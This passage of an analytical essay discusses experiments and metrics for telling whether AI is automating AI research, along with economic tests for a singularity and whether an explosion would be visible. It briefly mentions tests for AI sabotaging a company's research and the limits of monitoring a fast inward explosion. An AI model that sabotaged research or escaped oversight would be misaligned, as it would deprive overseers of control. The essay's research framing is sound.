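The experiment would take a long time. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took six months, then after 13.2 months software would be about eight times as efficient as at the start with r = 2, 4.6 times with r = 1 and 3.2 times with r = 0.5. Real groups would differ less, because people would still do part of the work. A partial explosion would at first look the same as a full one, so the experiment would have to continue until the easy ideas had run out.

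No company is likely to hold back its main research group in this way. A small group could do the experiment cheaply, but it might miss the most important ideas, because an idea's advantage can grow with the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

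### Taking AI away from research teams

A trial with whole teams would avoid the problems METR had with individual tasks, and it wouldn't have to deprive anyone of AI for long. When a new model is ready, the laboratory could randomly choose which teams get it first and make the others wait two months. Judges who didn't know which teams had the model could then compare the results.

Repeating this with every new model would show whether the uplift keeps growing. If each model lets a team do 1.3 times as much as the previous one did, the team does 3.7 times as much after five models as it did at the start. If the gains are instead 30 per cent, then 15, then 7.5 and so on, the team does about 1.7 times as much after five models and never much more. The standard picture requires something like the first pattern, while a tool that is running out of uses would produce the second.

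Teams share code, so the waiting teams would benefit from tools the others built with the new model. That would make the model look less useful than it is. Two months may also be too short to tell whether a research idea is useful, although a longer wait would cost the company more.

Taking away all AI would disrupt research more but be less informative, because heavy dependence on AI is consistent with every account, including ordinary progress. AI researchers have chosen projects that suit AI, so losing it suddenly would do more harm than never having had it. Similarly, a modern factory stops when the power fails, but its owners built it around electricity and could have built a different one around steam.

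### Taking people away

Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams. If AI alone catches up with the mixed teams, people have become unnecessary for those tasks, as the standard picture implies. If mixed teams stay ahead as the models improve, that supports the social account, but only if the advantage comes from working together. When people and agents do separate parts of a task, a better result may come only from the extra labour.

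The choice of tasks could decide the outcome, because long, vague projects favour teams of people and AI, while well-defined work that splits into parts favours AI alone. The outcome also depends on how skilled the people are, and human performance is hard to reproduce, so trials from different years are difficult to compare.

The most relevant results so far concern open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, messy tasks, including AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The project plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

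Such failures show that AI hasn't yet taken over research, but they are poor evidence about how soon it might. An AI that could do everything except choose the right question would fail completely without people, yet progress could speed up enormously once it learned to choose questions. Chan and colleagues warn that removing a last bottleneck like this might barely change the measured degree of automation. Tests in which AI does research without people could therefore keep producing bad papers until shortly before an explosion.

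### One model against many on the same budget

Existing comparisons of lone agents with teams mostly measure how well each does a task once. That isn't enough to test the social account, in which groups become more intelligent over time. A better experiment would give a lone agent and an organised group the same model, information and budget, and set them a long series of research problems. Both could save notes, write tools and train on their earlier work. If the group improved faster from one problem to the next, its organisation would be contributing to its growth in intelligence.

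Hutter points out that a larger society could evolve faster and might undergo an explosion if we regard it as a single "super-organism", but he doubts that this has to happen. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that the effect continues without limit, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve when more individuals take part.

The same experiment could separate the social account from the informational one. After 50 problems, the researchers would copy everything the group had written down and give it to a new lone agent and a new group. Another lone agent and another group would start without it. The figure of 50 is invented.

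| | Without the archive | With the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 20% solved | 38% solved |
| Organised group | 25% solved | 40% solved |

In this case, the archive adds at least 15 points and organisation adds at most five. That would support the informational account, because most of the improvement would remain without the group that produced it. If the lone agent stayed near 20 per cent with the archive while the group reached 40, the social account would be much more plausible.

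The experiment should also be run with several generations of models. Earlier tests suggest that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent is good enough. If that remained true with harder problems and better-organised teams, the social account would describe a stage in AI development rather than the way an explosion works. Adding people to the teams would make the experiment more realistic, but their wages would have to count towards the budget.

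### What laboratories could measure routinely

Experiments like these are expensive, so Chan and colleagues focus on metrics that companies could collect regularly. Ten of their 14 metrics could help tell the accounts apart.

| Metric | What it could separate |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | No accounts directly, but it gives early warning that automation is possible |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | The standard picture from the social account |
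| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed result | A full or partial explosion from ordinary progress |
| Staff surveys of AI use and uplift | Growing uplift from a one-time gain, though only weakly |
| AI's part in major decisions | The standard picture from accounts in which people keep directing research |
| How researchers spend their time | AI that takes over tasks from AI that only makes people faster at them |
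| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | The standard picture from accounts in which people stay necessary, but only late on |
| How a company divides its computing among different uses | Growing use of AI researchers from ordinary business growth |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Automation from ordinary progress, though only weakly |
| What AI may do without human approval | The standard picture from the view of AI as a tool |

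The other four concern oversight. They are tests of whether a company would catch an AI sabotaging its research, tests of whether models behave badly, the rate of faults in AI's work, and the number of real sabotage attempts. These matter for safety, but the accounts don't make different predictions about them.

Computing's share of research spending shows why one figure is rarely enough. Suppose a company spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on staff, so computing's share is 90 per cent. If AI replaces half of the staff and the company spends the savings on chips, the share rises to 95 per cent. If the company keeps all its staff and doubles its spending on computing to build a bigger model, the share rises to 94.7 per cent. How the company divides its computing could help to distinguish the two cases, because replacing staff should increase the amount it uses to run AI agents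 internally, whereas building a bigger model would increase the amount it uses for training.

A broader version of this metric, which Chan and colleagues credit to Philip Trammell, measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Automated software research would score poorly as long as people made the chips, so this is one of the few proposed measures that could distinguish a software explosion from one that includes factories.

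The number of researchers could mislead in the opposite direction. When AI can do most but not all of the work, each researcher becomes more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before it needs no human researchers. Like many of these metrics, headcount shows automation only after it has happened.

None of the 14 tracks how quickly knowledge spreads. It would be useful to add the time between a new method's first use at one laboratory and its first use elsewhere. The informational account implies that if knowledge spreads faster, progress should speed up everywhere. Anthropic evidently expects some such effect, since it redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

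### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy as a whole. He defined a singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

His model has two inputs, labour and computers, which he calls "information capital". Let α be the share of income that goes to capital. Then

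growth of output = α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. Suppose that effective capital grows by 15 per cent a year and labour doesn't grow at all. Output grows by 6 per cent when α is 0.4 and by 12 per cent when it is 0.8. Faster growth also pays for more computers, which raises growth again.

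Whether α rises depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, capital's share approaches 100 per cent and growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, scarce inputs hold the economy back, and better computers eventually make almost no difference. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let computers improve by 10 per cent a year, and growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, because total income grew faster than labour's share of it fell towards zero.

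Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
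| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Gains that official figures miss in computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent once capital's share reaches about 80 per cent. The share was around 40 per cent in 2015, so a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year would bring it to 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the final version, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (2021).

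These tests concern a different mechanism from Good's. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, points out that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Computers improve by the same 10 per cent every year, and growth accelerates because they replace other inputs. An economy could therefore pass all six tests without any machine designing a better one. AI could also take over AI research while the economy failed all six, because a few laboratories make up a tiny part of the economy.

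### Reading the tests during an AI boom

Heavy spending on AI makes economic data harder to interpret. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. A construction boom could therefore make the economy grow faster for a few years without an intelligence explosion.

Productivity is a better test than total output. The model implies that productivity growth should keep rising from year to year, so one good year would prove little.

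A rising capital share is weaker evidence, because it can have causes unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in industries with little competition. Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of the rise he found to housing or measurement error.

A long period of ordinary productivity growth would count against the claim that a social or informational explosion is already under way, since the benefits should appear wherever people work with AI or share knowledge. Defenders could reply that people take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

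### Could laboratories race ahead of everyone else?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They object to what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to its use.

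Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test. If AI cuts discovery to a week, patients get the drug after six years instead of ten, so the whole process is only about 1.7 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues also consider ways to shorten testing, asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the trials and how regulators could change their procedures. But people would have to trust even a good simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that where safety is critical, AI spreads decades after it is invented.

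Defenders of the standard picture can accept nearly all of this and reply that AI companies would speed up first. These companies make software, use their own products and can adopt a new model months before their customers see it. Their research could become many times faster while hospitals and factories worked much as before. On this view, one would expect steady economic growth just before an explosion or during its early stages.

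The reply is reasonable, but it needs a time limit. If an explosion is compatible with slow growth for any length of time, economic data can never count against one. Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the world quickly should be willing to say how soon after it arrives they expect clinical trials to get shorter or factories to multiply.

METR's survey suggests that evidence from laboratories wouldn't settle this dispute. METR asked superforecasters and experts how likely four extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5 per cent for every event, while the experts' was above 18 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when supposing that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but their estimates remained far apart. Many of the experts took a threefold acceleration to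 mean that AI would match human abilities generally. The superforecasters were split on that and also expected physical obstacles and human decisions to limit the effects.

Kapoor and colleagues do disagree with the standard picture about what happens inside laboratories. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on problems whose answers a computer can check and what it can do on open-ended ones. If that gap keeps growing, people will remain a bottleneck in AI research too. If AI starts to improve at open-ended research as quickly as it has at coding, that will remove the strongest reason to expect the speed-up to stay partial.

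### What nobody may be able to see

Publishing everything Anthropic redacted would let outsiders check METR's work, but it might not end the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals. An independent party would need to verify the figures, since a company that feared regulation might understate how much of its research is done by AI.

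Once a model reaches the top score on a benchmark, its successor can't score higher, so progress seems to stop even if it is accelerating. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking skill by February 2026. Measuring how much computation a model needs to pass helps, because that amount can keep falling. But the computation needed to score 50 per cent on a test might fall every year while the best score stayed at 75 per cent.

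Hutter asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the computer gets faster, their thoughts and their surroundings speed up together, and nothing changes for them except that the world outside appears to slow down. People watching from outside would see the simulated minds speed up, and perhaps become more intelligent, until they could no longer follow them. The activity might then look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

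His simulated minds fail to notice because they have nothing outside to compare themselves with. Researchers at an AI laboratory have calendars and lives outside work that don't speed up when the models improve. They could notice that a year's work now takes a month, at least while they still understood the work well enough to recognise it.

How much outsiders see also depends on the kind of explosion. Hutter distinguishes an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers, from an inward one, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently. Everyone would notice the factories and power stations of an outward explosion. An inward one, like a software explosion on existing chips, could happen inside buildings that look the same as before. Hutter thinks that in its later stages, outsiders might be able to monitor only crude physical properties, such as the heat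 the computers give off.
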